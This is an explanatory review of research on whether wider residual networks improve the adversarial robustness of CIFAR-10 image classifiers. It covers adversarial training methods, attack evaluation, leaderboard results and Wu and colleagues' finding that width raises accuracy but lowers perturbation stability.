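# Do Wider Networks Help Adversarially Trained Models?

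## Adversarial training, and how network width is measured

Adversarial training teaches an image classifier to keep its answer when an attacker alters the image slightly. Researchers usually apply it to very wide networks because they believe width makes a classifier harder to fool. Researchers have disputed whether and how much width improves robustness since Wu, Chen and colleagues (2020) found, in *Do Wider Neural Networks Really Help Adversarial Robustness?*, that wider networks classify more ordinary images correctly but change their answers more often under attack.

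### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that a network misclassifies even though it is very close to one the network classifies correctly. The change is usually too small for a person to notice. Normally trained networks have essentially no defence against adversarial examples. On RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, a normally trained network labels 94.78% of the test images correctly, but 0.0% after an attacker alters them.

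"Very close" needs a definition. Most of the research uses CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, each only 32 pixels on a side, with 50,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. Every pixel has three colour values between 0 and 255. The attacker may change all of them at once, but none by more than 8. On a scale from 0 to 1 that is 8/255, or about 3% of the range. The technical name for this rule is an ℓ∞ limit, since the ℓ∞ norm of a change is simply its largest single entry. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, adopted 8/255 as the fixed limit for CIFAR-10, on the grounds that a change this small should never alter what the picture actually shows. (A few papers use 0.031 instead, which is about 7.9/255 and makes the attacker's job very slightly harder.)

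### Training against the worst case

The standard formulation comes from Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss small. They put an attacker inside the average:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

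Here x is an image, y its correct label, δ the attacker's change and ε the limit on that change, 8/255. L is the loss, normally the cross-entropy, which is large when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximization is the attack, which finds the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer minimization is the training, which chooses weights that keep the loss low even under that change.

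Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a network of realistic size. Mądry and colleagues approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one step:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\big(x^{t} + \alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^{t}, y))\big)$$

The gradient shows, for each colour value, whether raising or lowering it would increase the loss. The attack uses only the gradient's sign, and moves every value by the same amount α in the direction that increases the loss. The projection Π then brings any value outside the limit back to it. Suppose a colour value starts at 100, its gradient stays positive, and α is 2. The value rises to 102, 104, 106 and 108, and the projection then holds it at 108, the limit.

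To train on CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues ran seven such steps from a random starting point near each image, then updated the weights as if the attacked images were the training set. Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimization, justifies this update when the loss is smooth and the attack finds its true maximum. Neither condition quite holds for a real network, so the support for the method is experimental. In experiments, the loss on attacked images falls steadily. Their network, ten times wider than the standard model they started from, classified 87.3% of clean test images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack.

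### The weight on robustness

The min-max objective has no dial for trading accuracy on clean images against resistance to attack. Wu and colleagues therefore work with a more general loss, which splits the two apart:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[L(\theta, x_i,y_i) + \lambda \max_{\hat{x}_i}\big(L(\theta, \hat{x}_i,y_i) - L(\theta, x_i,y_i)\big)\Big]$$

The first term is the natural risk, the loss on the unaltered (clean) image. The second is the rise in loss that the best allowed attack x̂ can cause, multiplied by a regularization weight λ. When λ = 1, the clean losses cancel, leaving only the loss on the attacked image, which is Mądry and colleagues' objective. When λ = 0.5, the formula is the average of the clean and attacked losses, an older objective. When λ is above 1, the clean loss has a negative coefficient overall, and Wu and colleagues have to adapt the method to use such values.

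Most of the argument about width concerns a variant called TRADES. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, began from an identity. A classifier fails on an attacked image either because it was wrong already or because it was right but the image lies within ε of the decision boundary, so that a small push carries it across. Robust error is thus natural error plus what they call boundary error. Their loss has one term for each:

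$$L(f(x), y) + \lambda \max_{\hat{x}} \mathrm{KL}\big(f(\hat{x}),\, f(x)\big)$$

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence replaces the rise in loss. It measures how far apart two sets of predicted probabilities are, and is zero when they agree. It does not use the correct label y, so it penalizes any difference between the clean prediction and the attacked one, even when the clean prediction is wrong.

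The notation for the penalty's weight varies between papers. Zhang and colleagues divide the penalty by λ, so their 1/λ = 6 is the λ = 6 of Wu and colleagues, and other papers write β for the same number. The weights in the two losses are also on different scales, because a KL divergence and a difference in cross-entropy are different quantities, so a λ of 2 in the first formula can't be compared with a λ of 2 in TRADES.

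A larger λ makes any change of prediction under attack more expensive relative to mistakes on clean images. Zhang and colleagues measured the effect on ResNet-18, a fairly small network, using a 20-step PGD attack:

| λ in TRADES | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 |

Increasing λ gives a better trade-off when λ is small. Raising it from 0.1 to 1 adds 18 points of robust accuracy and loses about 4 points of natural accuracy, while raising it from 3 to 5 adds one point and loses 2. If λ is large enough, the penalty favours a network that gives every image the same label, because its prediction never changes. Zhang and colleagues give a toy example in which such a classifier has the lower robust error. Points lie on a line, and their correct labels alternate in strips of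 width ε. A classifier that labels every point correctly can be attacked everywhere, so its robust error is 100%. One that always answers "positive" is wrong half the time, but no attack can change its answer, so its robust error is 50%.

The main CIFAR-10 experiments used a much wider network, with λ = 1 and λ = 6. A large part of the dispute is whether a value of λ that suits a small network also suits a wide one.

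### Wide residual networks

A convolutional image classifier passes an image through a series of layers. Each layer produces a stack of grids called channels, and each channel records how strongly a particular pattern appears at each position in the image. The network's depth is the number of layers, and its width is the number of channels per layer.

Nearly all the evidence on width comes from one family of networks, which Zagoruyko and Komodakis (2016) designed in *Wide Residual Networks* to test whether widening works better than deepening. These networks are built from residual blocks. Each block is a pair of convolutional layers whose output is added to their input, so the block only has to learn a correction. The blocks come in three groups, and a widening factor, k, sets the number of channels in each. The first group has 16k channels on a 32 × 32 grid, the second has 32k on a 16 ×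 16 grid, and the third has 64k on an 8 × 8 grid. Setting k = 1 gives the original thin network. Mądry and colleagues' model uses k = 10, so its groups have 160, 320 and 640 channels.

In the label WRN-d-k, d is the depth and k is the widening factor. WRN-34-10 has 34 layers and a widening factor of 10, and the top network on RobustBench is a WRN-94-16.

The number of parameters grows much faster with k than with d. A layer with 3 × 3 filters needs nine weights for every pairing of an input channel with an output channel, so multiplying both numbers of channels by k multiplies the number of weights by k². In the third group, a typical layer has 9 × 64k × 64k weights, which is about 37,000 at k = 1 and 3.7 million at k = 10. Adding blocks adds layers of the same size, so growth with depth is linear. Zagoruyko and Komodakis' counts at depth 40 follow the k² rule closely, with 0.6, 2.2, 8.9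 and 35.7 million parameters at k = 1, 2, 4 and 8. Computation grows in the same way, which matters more in adversarial training because, as Zhang and colleagues note, it is typically more than ten times slower than ordinary training.

Three network sizes are common in the robustness literature. *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples* (Gowal, Qin and colleagues, 2020) gives their parameter counts as 36 million for WRN-28-10, 186 million for WRN-34-20 and 267 million for WRN-70-16. WRN-34-20 has only six more layers than WRN-28-10, so most of its additional parameters come from doubling the width factor k. WRN-70-16 is narrower than WRN-34-20 but has more parameters because it is twice as deep.

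Increasing k from 1 to 10 at a fixed depth also multiplies the number of parameters by roughly a hundred, so any result about width in this family is partly a result about size. In theoretical work, width often has a simpler meaning. In Wu and colleagues' proofs, it is the number m of units in each layer of a fully connected network, which has no channels or stages.

### Measuring robustness

Natural accuracy is the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly whatever the attacker does within the limit. Nobody can compute robust accuracy exactly for networks like these, so researchers run an attack and count the images that are still classified correctly. Croce and colleagues stress that the result is only an upper bound, because the attack may have missed adversarial versions of some images. Weak attacks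 miss more of them and so overstate robust accuracy more.

*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) identifies the fixed step size and the cross-entropy loss as the two main reasons PGD can be weak. When a network is extremely confident in the right answer, the gradient of the cross-entropy becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no gradient to follow. On one CIFAR-10 classifier, an attack using that loss left 79.67% of the images correctly classified, although the true robust accuracy was at most 40.22%. Dividing the network's raw scores by a constant restored the gradients without changing any predictions.

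Croce and Hein's remedy, AutoAttack, is a fixed set of four attacks with no settings to tune. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One keeps the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that doesn't change when the scores are rescaled. The third attack, FAB, looks for the smallest change to the image that produces a mistake. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search and needs no gradients. The model counts as wrong on an image if any of the four attacks succeeds.

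They ran it on 49 published models and measured a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported in all but one case, by more than 10 points in 13 of them. Networks trained by the standard methods had fairly small drops. Mądry and colleagues' model went from 47.04% to 44.04%, and the TRADES model from 56.43% to 53.08%. Another defence dropped from 60.6% to 36.64%.

A drop of three points matters because it isn't the same for every network, and the improvements that people argue over are often only a point or two. Training against PGD favors anything that lowers the loss PGD can reach. A network can lower that loss by having fewer adversarial examples, or by having a loss surface on which PGD fails to find them, and this second kind of improvement disappears under a different attack. Gowal and colleagues found a clear case when they trained networks on attacks built with either the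 usual cross-entropy loss or a "margin" loss. The margin version had higher accuracy under 40-step PGD (54.72% to 53.87%) but lower accuracy under AutoAttack combined with another strong attack (48.79% to 50.80%).

Even two PGD-20 results may not be comparable, because the attack's step size can differ. Wu and colleagues use a step size of 0.007 and report that the 0.003 used in earlier papers makes the attack less effective. PGD-20 and AutoAttack both remain in use. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), for example, reports results on both for a WRN-34-10.

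Measured robustness also depends on when in training it is measured. Longer training rarely hurts in ordinary deep learning, but *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (Rice, Wong and Kolter, 2020) showed that it can make adversarially trained models less robust. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy under a 10-step PGD attack peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, then fell to 48.6% by the end of training, even as the loss on attacked training images kept falling. They called this robust overfitting. It also occurred in their reproduction of TRADES, where robust accuracy fell from 55.9% to 49.4%. The first drop, of 8.2 points, is larger than the 7.5-point gain Zhang and colleagues got on a WRN-34-10 by raising λ from 1 to 6, which increased accuracy under PGD-20 from 49.14% to 56.61%.

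The usual remedy is early stopping, which means measuring the network's robust accuracy throughout training and keeping the weights that score highest. Choosing those weights on the test set inflates the reported accuracy, so they are properly chosen on separate held-out images. Rice and colleagues concluded that plain adversarial training with early stopping does as well as TRADES. Gowal and colleagues stopped both methods early, using held-out images to choose the weights, and tested with stronger attacks. They still found TRADES about one percentage point better, at 51.91% against 50.80%.

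## Why robustness researchers adopted very wide networks

The case for wide networks starts with the idea that resisting attacks can require a more flexible classifier than fitting clean data does. Suppose a straight line separates two classes of points on a plane. That line is enough for clean data, but an ℓ∞ attacker can move each point anywhere within a small square around it, so a robust classifier has to keep the whole square on the correct side. If the line cuts through a square, the attacker can push that point across. A boundary that avoids every square may have to bend between them, which a linear classifier's boundary can't do.

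Mądry and colleagues concluded that a network needs much more capacity to withstand strong attacks than to classify clean images. Capacity is the range of functions a network can represent. It limits how far training can reduce the loss in the min-max objective, because training cannot find a decision boundary outside that range. The argument applies to depth as well as width, since extra layers also add capacity, but they tested it by widening their networks.

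### Narrow and wide networks under attack

They began with MNIST, a collection of greyscale images of handwritten digits, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their first network had two filters in one convolutional layer, four in the next and 64 units in a fully connected layer. They then kept doubling all of these numbers. Small networks could learn to recognize the digits in ordinary training, but when trained against PGD they gave every image the same label, like the constant classifier in Zhang and colleagues' toy example. A much larger network, with 32 and 64 filters and 1,024 units, classified 98.8% of clean digits correctly and 89.3% under the strongest PGD attack they tried.

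The MNIST result shows that a network can be too small for adversarial training. Their CIFAR-10 experiment gives more direct evidence on whether widening still helps once a network is large enough to learn. They took a standard ResNet and a version with layers ten times wider, and trained both in three ways: on clean images, on images attacked with a single large gradient step (the fast gradient sign method, or FGSM), and on images attacked with seven-step PGD.

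| Network | Training images | Natural accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow | Clean | 92.7 | 0.8 |
| Wide | Clean | 95.2 | 3.5 |
| Narrow | FGSM | 87.4 | 0.0 |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3 | 0.0 |
| Narrow | PGD | 79.4 | 43.7 |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3 | 45.8 |

Both FGSM-trained networks failed completely against PGD, so width does not make up for a weak attack during training. With PGD training, the results fit the capacity argument well. Training on attacked images instead of clean ones lowered the narrow network's natural accuracy by 13.3 points, but the wide network's by only 7.9.

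The gain in robust accuracy was much smaller, at 2.1 points, and it came from the wide network's higher accuracy before the attack. The attack caused errors on roughly 45% of the images that the narrow network had classified correctly, and on roughly 48% for the wide network.

Width helped more against an attacker who can't see inside the network and must build the attack on a separately trained copy. In that setting, the wide network's robust accuracy under seven-step PGD was 64.2%, compared with 57.7% for the narrow one. Mądry and colleagues described their CIFAR-10 results as "still far from satisfactory" and expected larger networks to improve them.

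### Rice and colleagues' width sweep

Two networks aren't enough to establish a trend, but Rice and colleagues trained a series of wide ResNets, all 28 layers deep, and varied only the widening factor. The widest had a factor of 20, the most their hardware could handle. They trained every network the same way, using a ten-step PGD attack and a learning rate that dropped tenfold after 100 passes through the data and again after 150. They measured robust error (100% minus robust accuracy) under the same kind of attack.

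Researchers wanted to know how width relates to robust overfitting. Longer training and larger networks both make it easier to fit the training images. Since longer training reduced robust accuracy, a larger network might have reduced it too. In ordinary deep learning, larger networks usually don't reduce accuracy, because of a pattern called double descent. As a network grows, its test error first falls, then rises as the network approaches the size at which it can just fit the whole training set, then falls again.

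Rice and colleagues found double descent in adversarial training too. For networks trained to the end, the second descent began at a widening factor of about 5, well below the width needed to fit all the attacked training images, and robust error kept falling up to a factor of 20. Robust error also fell with width at the best checkpoint, the point in each training run where robust error on the test set was lowest.

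| Network | Robust error at best checkpoint (%) | Robust error at end of training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| WRN-28-10 | 43.2 | 51.4 |
| WRN-28-20 | 41.8 | 48.8 |

Doubling the width therefore reduced robust error by 1.4 points at the best checkpoint and by 2.6 points at the end of training. The widest network still overfit, with robust error rising 7 points between its best checkpoint and the end, compared with 8.2 for the WRN-28-10. Early stopping helped far more than width. A WRN-28-10 stopped at its best checkpoint had a lower robust error than a WRN-28-20 trained to the end, even though it had about a quarter of the weights.

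This is the best early evidence that width helps, because the depth, data, loss and training schedule all stayed the same. The difference is probably not noise. When Gowal and colleagues trained the same WRN-28-10 ten times, robust accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.23 points, though under a stronger set of attacks. Choosing the checkpoint on the test set probably matters little too. When Rice and colleagues instead used 1,000 held-out training images to choose the checkpoint for a smaller ResNet-18, robust error rose only from 46.7% to 46.9%.

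Robust error includes ordinary mistakes, so a wider network can reduce it just by making fewer of them, as in Mądry and colleagues' experiment. Their result therefore supports a narrower claim than "wider networks are harder to fool".

### From WRN-34-10 to WRN-94-16

RobustBench gives the architecture of each of its models, so its CIFAR-10 list also shows what researchers chose to train. It lists both Mądry and colleagues' model and the TRADES model as WRN-34-10s, and many later defences used the same network. Researchers were somewhat loose about the depth, even early on. Rice and colleagues describe the TRADES network as 28 layers deep, and they used a WRN-28-10 to compare plain adversarial training with TRADES on what they took to be the same architecture.

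A second standard, the WRN-28-10, developed for training with extra data. In 2019, Carmon and colleagues added 500,000 unlabelled images to the CIFAR-10 training set and used an ordinary classifier to label them. Their WRN-28-10 reached 59.53% under AutoAttack, over six points above TRADES. Most later work with extra images also used a WRN-28-10. *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, from 2020, has two entries on RobustBench, a WRN-34-10 trained without extra data and a WRN-28-10 trained with it. The method itself gives no obvious reason to change the network, so the likely reason is that each result had to be comparable with earlier results of the same kind.

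The networks then grew, and by 2020 several groups were using WRN-34-20, including Rice and colleagues for their leaderboard entry. Later that year Gowal and colleagues introduced a WRN-70-16, which became the usual choice for record attempts. In 2024 Bartoldson and colleagues designed the WRN-94-16 that now leads the ranking, using scaling laws (formulas for how robustness grows with model size, data and computation). Even Wu and colleagues, whose 2020 paper questioned the benefits of width, have a WRN-34-15 on the list, in 30th place with 60.65%.

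Since 2020, the networks robustness researchers use have grown mostly in depth. The widening factor reached 20 and then went back to 16, while the number of layers rose from 34 to 70 and then 94. All of these networks are still very wide by ordinary standards.

### Why the convention lasted

Researchers kept using wide ResNets in large part because it made results easier to compare. Gowal and colleagues say they chose wide ResNets for consistency with earlier work. This consistency is useful because new defences often improve robust accuracy by a percentage point or less, and changing the network can easily have a larger effect.

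*Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025), a typical case, compares its new training loss with Gowal and colleagues' version of TRADES. On a WRN-28-10, the new loss gives 55.79% under AutoAttack and TRADES gives 55.19%, a difference of 0.6 points. With the new loss, a WRN-70-16 reaches 57.77%, about two points more than the WRN-28-10. If the two losses had been tested on networks of different sizes, readers could not have told whether the loss or the network caused the difference. The same concern applies to *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026), which still tests defences from 2023 and 2026 on a WRN-34-10.

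The standard training recipe also favoured wide ResNets. Researchers had tuned it on them, so other architectures could look worse than they were. The clearest example is the vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and learns how they relate to one another, instead of passing filters over the image. *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, a 2025 conference paper by Wu, Song and colleagues, reports that a transformer trained with stochastic gradient descent, the usual optimizer for wide ResNets, reached a natural accuracy of only 75.06%. (The lead author is not the Wu of the 2020 width paper.) With the Lion optimizer, the transformer reached 94.35%. The same switch barely changed a WRN-28-10's accuracy under AutoAttack, which went from 67.31% to 67.42%.

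The largest of these networks are rarely used outside robustness research. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) measures how much natural accuracy each robust model loses compared with an ordinarily trained network of the same design. For WRN-70-16 and WRN-94-16, Bunzel found no published accuracy from ordinary training and used figures for related architectures instead. Wide ResNets also dominate only on small images. On ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, Wu, Song and colleagues note that transformer-based models lead the robustness ranking.

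### The leaderboard in 2026

In April 2026, RobustBench listed 98 defended models for CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 8/255. Of these, 74 were wide ResNets, including modified versions and ensembles that contain one, and they filled the top 21 places. WRN-28-10 and WRN-34-10 accounted for 43 of the 74.

These numbers reflect what researchers trained more than what works best. Most of the other 24 models are small, such as ResNet-18, and a WRN-70-16 should beat a ResNet-18 on size alone. The list has very few large networks of other kinds.

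The top five were as follows, ranked by "best known" accuracy, which is the lowest robust accuracy from any accepted evaluation. The extra images are synthetic, meaning a generative model produced them.

| Rank | Network | Extra images | Natural accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Best known (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | WRN-94-16 | 300 million | 93.68 | 73.71 | 73.71 |
| 2 | WRN-94-16 with MeanSparse | 300 million | 93.60 | 75.28 | 73.10 |
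| 3 | WRN-82-8 | 300 million | 93.11 | 71.59 | 71.59 |
| 4 | WRN-70-16, modified | 50 million | 93.27 | 71.07 | 71.07 |
| 5 | WRN-70-16 | 50 million | 93.25 | 70.69 | 70.69 |

MeanSparse modifies the first-placed network after training to suppress small variations in its internal features. Under AutoAttack it appears to add about 1.6 points. An attack adapted to the new component lowers robust accuracy to 73.10%, slightly below the original network. Bunzel ranks models by AutoAttack alone and so puts MeanSparse first. In July 2026 Bunzel counted the same 98 models, none newer than 2024.

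Wu, Song and colleagues trained a large vision transformer, ViT-L/2, that is not on the leaderboard but outperforms the WRN-94-16. It reached 95.76% natural accuracy and 74.97% under AutoAttack, 1.26 points above the WRN-94-16. They compared it with the 71.07% model now in fourth place, so the margin they report is larger. Much of the gain came from a very long training run. The transformer reached 72.17% after 2,000 passes through the data and 74.97% after 10,000. No wide ResNet in their comparison was trained for that long. A smaller transformer, ViT-B/2, offers a fairer comparison. With a third of the parameters of a WRN-70-16, it reached 71.31% after 2,000 passes, against 70.69% for the wide ResNet.

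Wang (2026), in *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword*, reports a higher figure for a modified WRN-94-16. Wang replaced the network's final decision rule with one based on distances to typical examples of each class. Robust accuracy rose from 74.1% to 76.4%, while natural accuracy fell from 93.7% to 91.9%. Because the new rule makes abrupt jumps that block ordinary gradient attacks, Wang designed a separate test that attacks smoother stand-ins for the network and adds a random-search attack. The 76.4% is therefore not directly comparable with the leaderboard's figures. The gain also came from changing the classifier at the end of the network, while the width of the rest stayed the same.

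### Why the ranking cannot isolate width

Robust accuracy rose from about 53% with WRN-34-10 to nearly 74% with WRN-94-16, but almost everything else about training changed over the same years, so the gain can't be attributed to network size alone.

In 2020, Gowal and colleagues set a record of 57.20% accuracy under AutoAttack without extra data, using a WRN-70-16. The best earlier model, a WRN-34-20, had reached 53.74%. But they had also switched to TRADES, replaced the usual activation function with a smoother one called SiLU, and tested the network with a running average of its weights from training instead of the final weights. A WRN-34-20 with these changes reached 56.86%, so 3.12 of the 3.46 points came without any change in network size. The other 0.34 came with the switch to the WRN-70-16, which is hardly evidence for width because that network is narrower.

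In separate tests of some of the ingredients on a WRN-28-10, evaluated with AutoAttack combined with another strong attack, weight averaging added 1.41 points of robust accuracy and SiLU added 0.8. Extra data had by far the largest effect. Adding 500,000 images raised the robust accuracy of plain adversarial training from 50.80% to 58.41%, a gain of 7.6 points with no change in width.

Several comparisons within RobustBench make the same point:

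- The WRN-28-10 models range from 0.00% to 67.73%, although they have the same depth and widening factor.
- A WRN-34-10 from 2024 reaches 57.09% without extra data, while Gowal and colleagues' far larger WRN-70-16 has a best-known figure of 57.14%.
- A small ResNet-18 trained with 100 million synthetic images reaches 58.50%, more than either of them.
- The WRN-82-8 in third place is half as wide as the two WRN-70-16 models just below it. It is deeper, and it had six times as many synthetic images.

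Three papers come close to isolating width because each has leaderboard entries for both a WRN-34-10 and a WRN-34-20, which have the same depth and were trained without extra data. In *Learnable Boundary Guided Adversarial Training*, the wider network scores 53.57% under AutoAttack and the narrower one 52.86%. The figures are 57.71% and 56.94% in *LTD*, and 58.09% and 57.30% in *Data filtering for efficient adversarial training*. If each paper trained its two networks in the same way, doubling the width raised robust accuracy by 0.7 to 0.8 points in every pair, a small but consistent gain for about four times as many weights. Natural accuracy rose by 0.5 and 0.8 points in two of the pairs and fell by 0.4 in the third. The leaderboard doesn't record how often predictions change under attack, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain in robust accuracy came from fewer ordinary mistakes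 and how much from greater stability.

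## The finding that width raises accuracy but lowers stability

Wu and colleagues compared networks of different widths, counting ordinary mistakes separately from answers that changed under attack. Wider networks made fewer ordinary mistakes but changed their answers slightly more often. Beyond some width, the extra changes could cancel or outweigh the gain in accuracy, leaving a wider network no more robust than a narrower one, or even less so.

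### The two parts of the training loss

The researchers first trained a WRN-34-1 and a WRN-34-10 using TRADES with λ = 6, the weight Zhang and colleagues had used for their best result. They tracked the clean loss and the penalty for changed predictions over 100 passes through the data. The wide network had the lower clean loss, as expected, but also the higher penalty, which suggests that width does not make a classifier better at everything.

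The preprint version, *Does Network Width Really Help Adversarial Robustness?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2020), has more plots of this kind in its appendix. The pattern recurs on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, and in DenseNet, a network in which each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers. Wu and colleagues argue that because the gap appears in the losses during training, it isn't a form of robust overfitting.

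A higher penalty doesn't necessarily mean that more predictions change, though, because the KL divergence also depends on how confident the network is. Suppose there are only two classes, and a thin network gives the correct one a probability of 0.6. An attack that lowers this to 0.4 changes the prediction, but the divergence is only 0.08. A more confident wide network might start at 0.95 and fall to 0.55. Its prediction stays the same, yet the divergence is 0.69. We would have to count the changed predictions to know whether wide networks have more of them.

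### Correct images and stable images

Wu and colleagues call an image stable if no allowed attack changes the class the network predicts for it, whether or not that class is correct. A photograph of a cat that the network labels "dog" before and after every attack is stable. *Perturbation stability* is the share of test images that are stable, and it leads to a simple identity:

$$\{\text{robust images}\} = \{\text{correctly classified images}\} \cap \{\text{stable images}\}$$

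An image is robust exactly when it is both correctly classified and stable. If an image is robust, the network gives the correct label to every allowed version of it. The unaltered image is one of those versions, so the network classifies it correctly, and the image is stable because all the versions get the same label. Conversely, if the network labels the unaltered image correctly and no attack changes that label, every version gets the correct label, so the image is robust.

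In a hypothetical test of ten images, a thin network labels images 1 to 7 correctly and 8 to 10 wrongly, and the attack changes its answers on images 6, 7 and 10. Natural accuracy is 70%. Stability is also 70%, because seven answers stay the same, including the wrong answers on images 8 and 9. Only images 1 to 5 are both correct and stable, so robust accuracy is 50%.

Now suppose a wider network labels images 1 to 9 correctly, but the attack changes its answers on images 7 to 10. Natural accuracy rises to 90% and stability falls to 60%. Robust accuracy is 60%, so the wider network is more robust despite being less stable. If the attack also changed its answers on images 5 and 6, stability and robust accuracy would both be 40%, and the wider network would be less robust.

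Counting the images gives a formula that is useful for reading the experiments:

$$\text{robust} = \text{natural} + \text{stability} - 100\% + \text{(wrong and unstable)}$$

For the thin network in the example, that is 70 + 70 − 100 + 10 = 50%.

Zhang and colleagues use a closely related decomposition. Their boundary error is the share of images that are correct but unstable (images 6 and 7 for the thin network). Unlike boundary error, perturbation stability also covers the images the network gets wrong, which count as stable if the wrong answer doesn't change.

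### Results with the weight held fixed

For the main experiment, Wu and colleagues trained 34-layer wide ResNets with widening factors of 1, 5 and 10, using either TRADES with λ = 6 or plain adversarial training (λ = 1 in their general loss). They trained each network three times and attacked it with 20-step PGD. The ± figures give the spread over the three runs.

| Training | Widening factor | Natural accuracy (%) | Perturbation stability (%) | Robust accuracy, PGD-20 (%) |
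|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 1 | 76.26 ± 0.10 | 69.33 ± 0.05 | 47.81 ± 0.09 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 5 | 84.44 ± 0.06 | 68.27 ± 0.22 | 54.45 ± 0.16 |
| TRADES, λ = 6 | 10 | 84.90 ± 0.80 | 67.25 ± 0.39 | 54.18 ± 0.39 |
| Plain, λ = 1 | 1 | 77.30 ± 0.01 | 66.48 ± 0.24 | 47.99 ± 0.16 |
| Plain, λ = 1 | 5 | 85.82 ± 0.01 | 62.23 ± 0.42 | 50.87 ± 0.42 |
| Plain, λ = 1 | 10 | 85.62 ± 0.81 | 61.62 ± 0.46 | 50.12 ± 0.13 |

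With TRADES, stability falls by about one point at each increase in width, from factor 1 to 5 and from 5 to 10, and both drops are larger than the spread across runs. Natural accuracy gains much more, but nearly all of that gain comes from the first increase. The second adds only 0.46 points, which is less than the spread at factor 10. Wu and colleagues therefore think a network can be too wide for its λ, because accuracy levels off while stability keeps falling. As a result, robust accuracy rises by 6.64 points and then falls by 0.27.

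Plain adversarial training loses more stability, 4.86 points in all, mostly between width factors 1 and 5. Natural accuracy doesn't rise from 5 to 10. So at the default weights, the claim that width raises accuracy rests mostly on a comparison with a very thin network.

Wu and colleagues also tested the claim on ImageNet, using a fast method that trains on one-step attacks. They doubled the width of a 50-layer wide ResNet and kept λ at 1. Stability fell from 72.29% to 70.10%, in line with the CIFAR-10 results. But robust accuracy rose from 38.34% to 51.65%, because natural accuracy rose from 53.24% to 66.67%, counting an image as correct if the true class was among the network's five best guesses. They report neither repeat runs nor the size of the attack. If the result holds, width helped a great deal on ImageNet even though stability fell.

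"Do Wider Networks Help Adversarially Trained Models?" traces the lower stability to a larger local Lipschitz constant in wider networks, which means the loss can change faster around each image. The paper proposes raising λ as networks get wider.

### Which images become unstable

Since the identity concerns sets of images, the averages in the table are enough to work out how many images fall into each of the four possible groups. For the TRADES networks the shares are:

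| Group of test images (%) | Factor 1 | Factor 5 | Factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct and stable | 47.81 | 54.45 | 54.18 |
| Correct but unstable | 28.45 | 29.99 | 30.72 |
| Wrong but stable | 21.52 | 13.82 | 13.07 |
| Wrong and unstable | 2.22 | 1.74 | 2.03 |

Stability is the sum of the "correct and stable" and "wrong but stable" rows. Between factors 1 and 5, the share of correct, stable images rose by 6.64 points, and the share of wrong, stable images fell by 7.70. Stability therefore fell only because there were fewer stable wrong answers, which is not much of a weakness. Among the images each network classified correctly, 62.7% withstood the attack for the thin network, 64.5% at factor 5 and 63.8% at factor 10, so by this measure both wider networks were slightly more robust than the thin one.

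Wrong answers look oddly stable. About 91% of the thin network's mistakes stayed the same under attack, compared with 63% of its correct answers. This is probably because PGD raises the loss on the *correct* label. When the network is already wrong, this pushes the image further from the right answer but does little to make the network switch to a different wrong one. An attack on the network's own prediction would probably change many more of these answers. It would also lower the thin network's stability the most, since that network makes the most mistakes.

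This objection is much weaker for plain adversarial training. The share of correct answers that withstood the attack fell from 62.1% at factor 1 to 59.3% at factor 5 and 58.5% at factor 10. The share was also lower for Mądry and colleagues' wide networks than for their narrow ones. Wider networks trained this way seem easier to push off a correct answer. For TRADES at λ = 6, the only evidence of this is the small drop between factors 5 and 10.

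### Is factor 10 less robust than factor 5?

The most surprising claim is that widening can reduce robust accuracy itself. Wu and colleagues point out that a network with a width factor of 5 does slightly better than one with a factor of 10, which has about four times as many weights. In the TRADES results the gap is 0.27 points, while the three runs at factor 10 have a spread of 0.39, so three runs per network are too few to establish the difference.

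The preprint has a larger gap for the same comparison, with 54.30% at factor 5 and 53.75% at factor 10, each with a spread of 0.23. One row of the preprint's table, for a larger λ, is identical to a row in the published version, so the two sets of runs probably overlap and the preprint doesn't count as a second experiment.

The other attacks that Wu and colleagues tried at λ = 6 provide better evidence. C&W, named after Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, follows gradients as PGD does but uses a loss based on the gap between the correct class's score and the highest other score. FAB and Square are two of the four attacks in AutoAttack.

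| Dataset | Widening factor | PGD-20 (%) | C&W (%) | FAB (%) | Square (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 47.92 | 44.95 | 44.31 | 49.25 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5 | 54.50 | 53.14 | 52.13 | 56.79 |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 54.23 | 54.02 | 52.68 | 57.64 |
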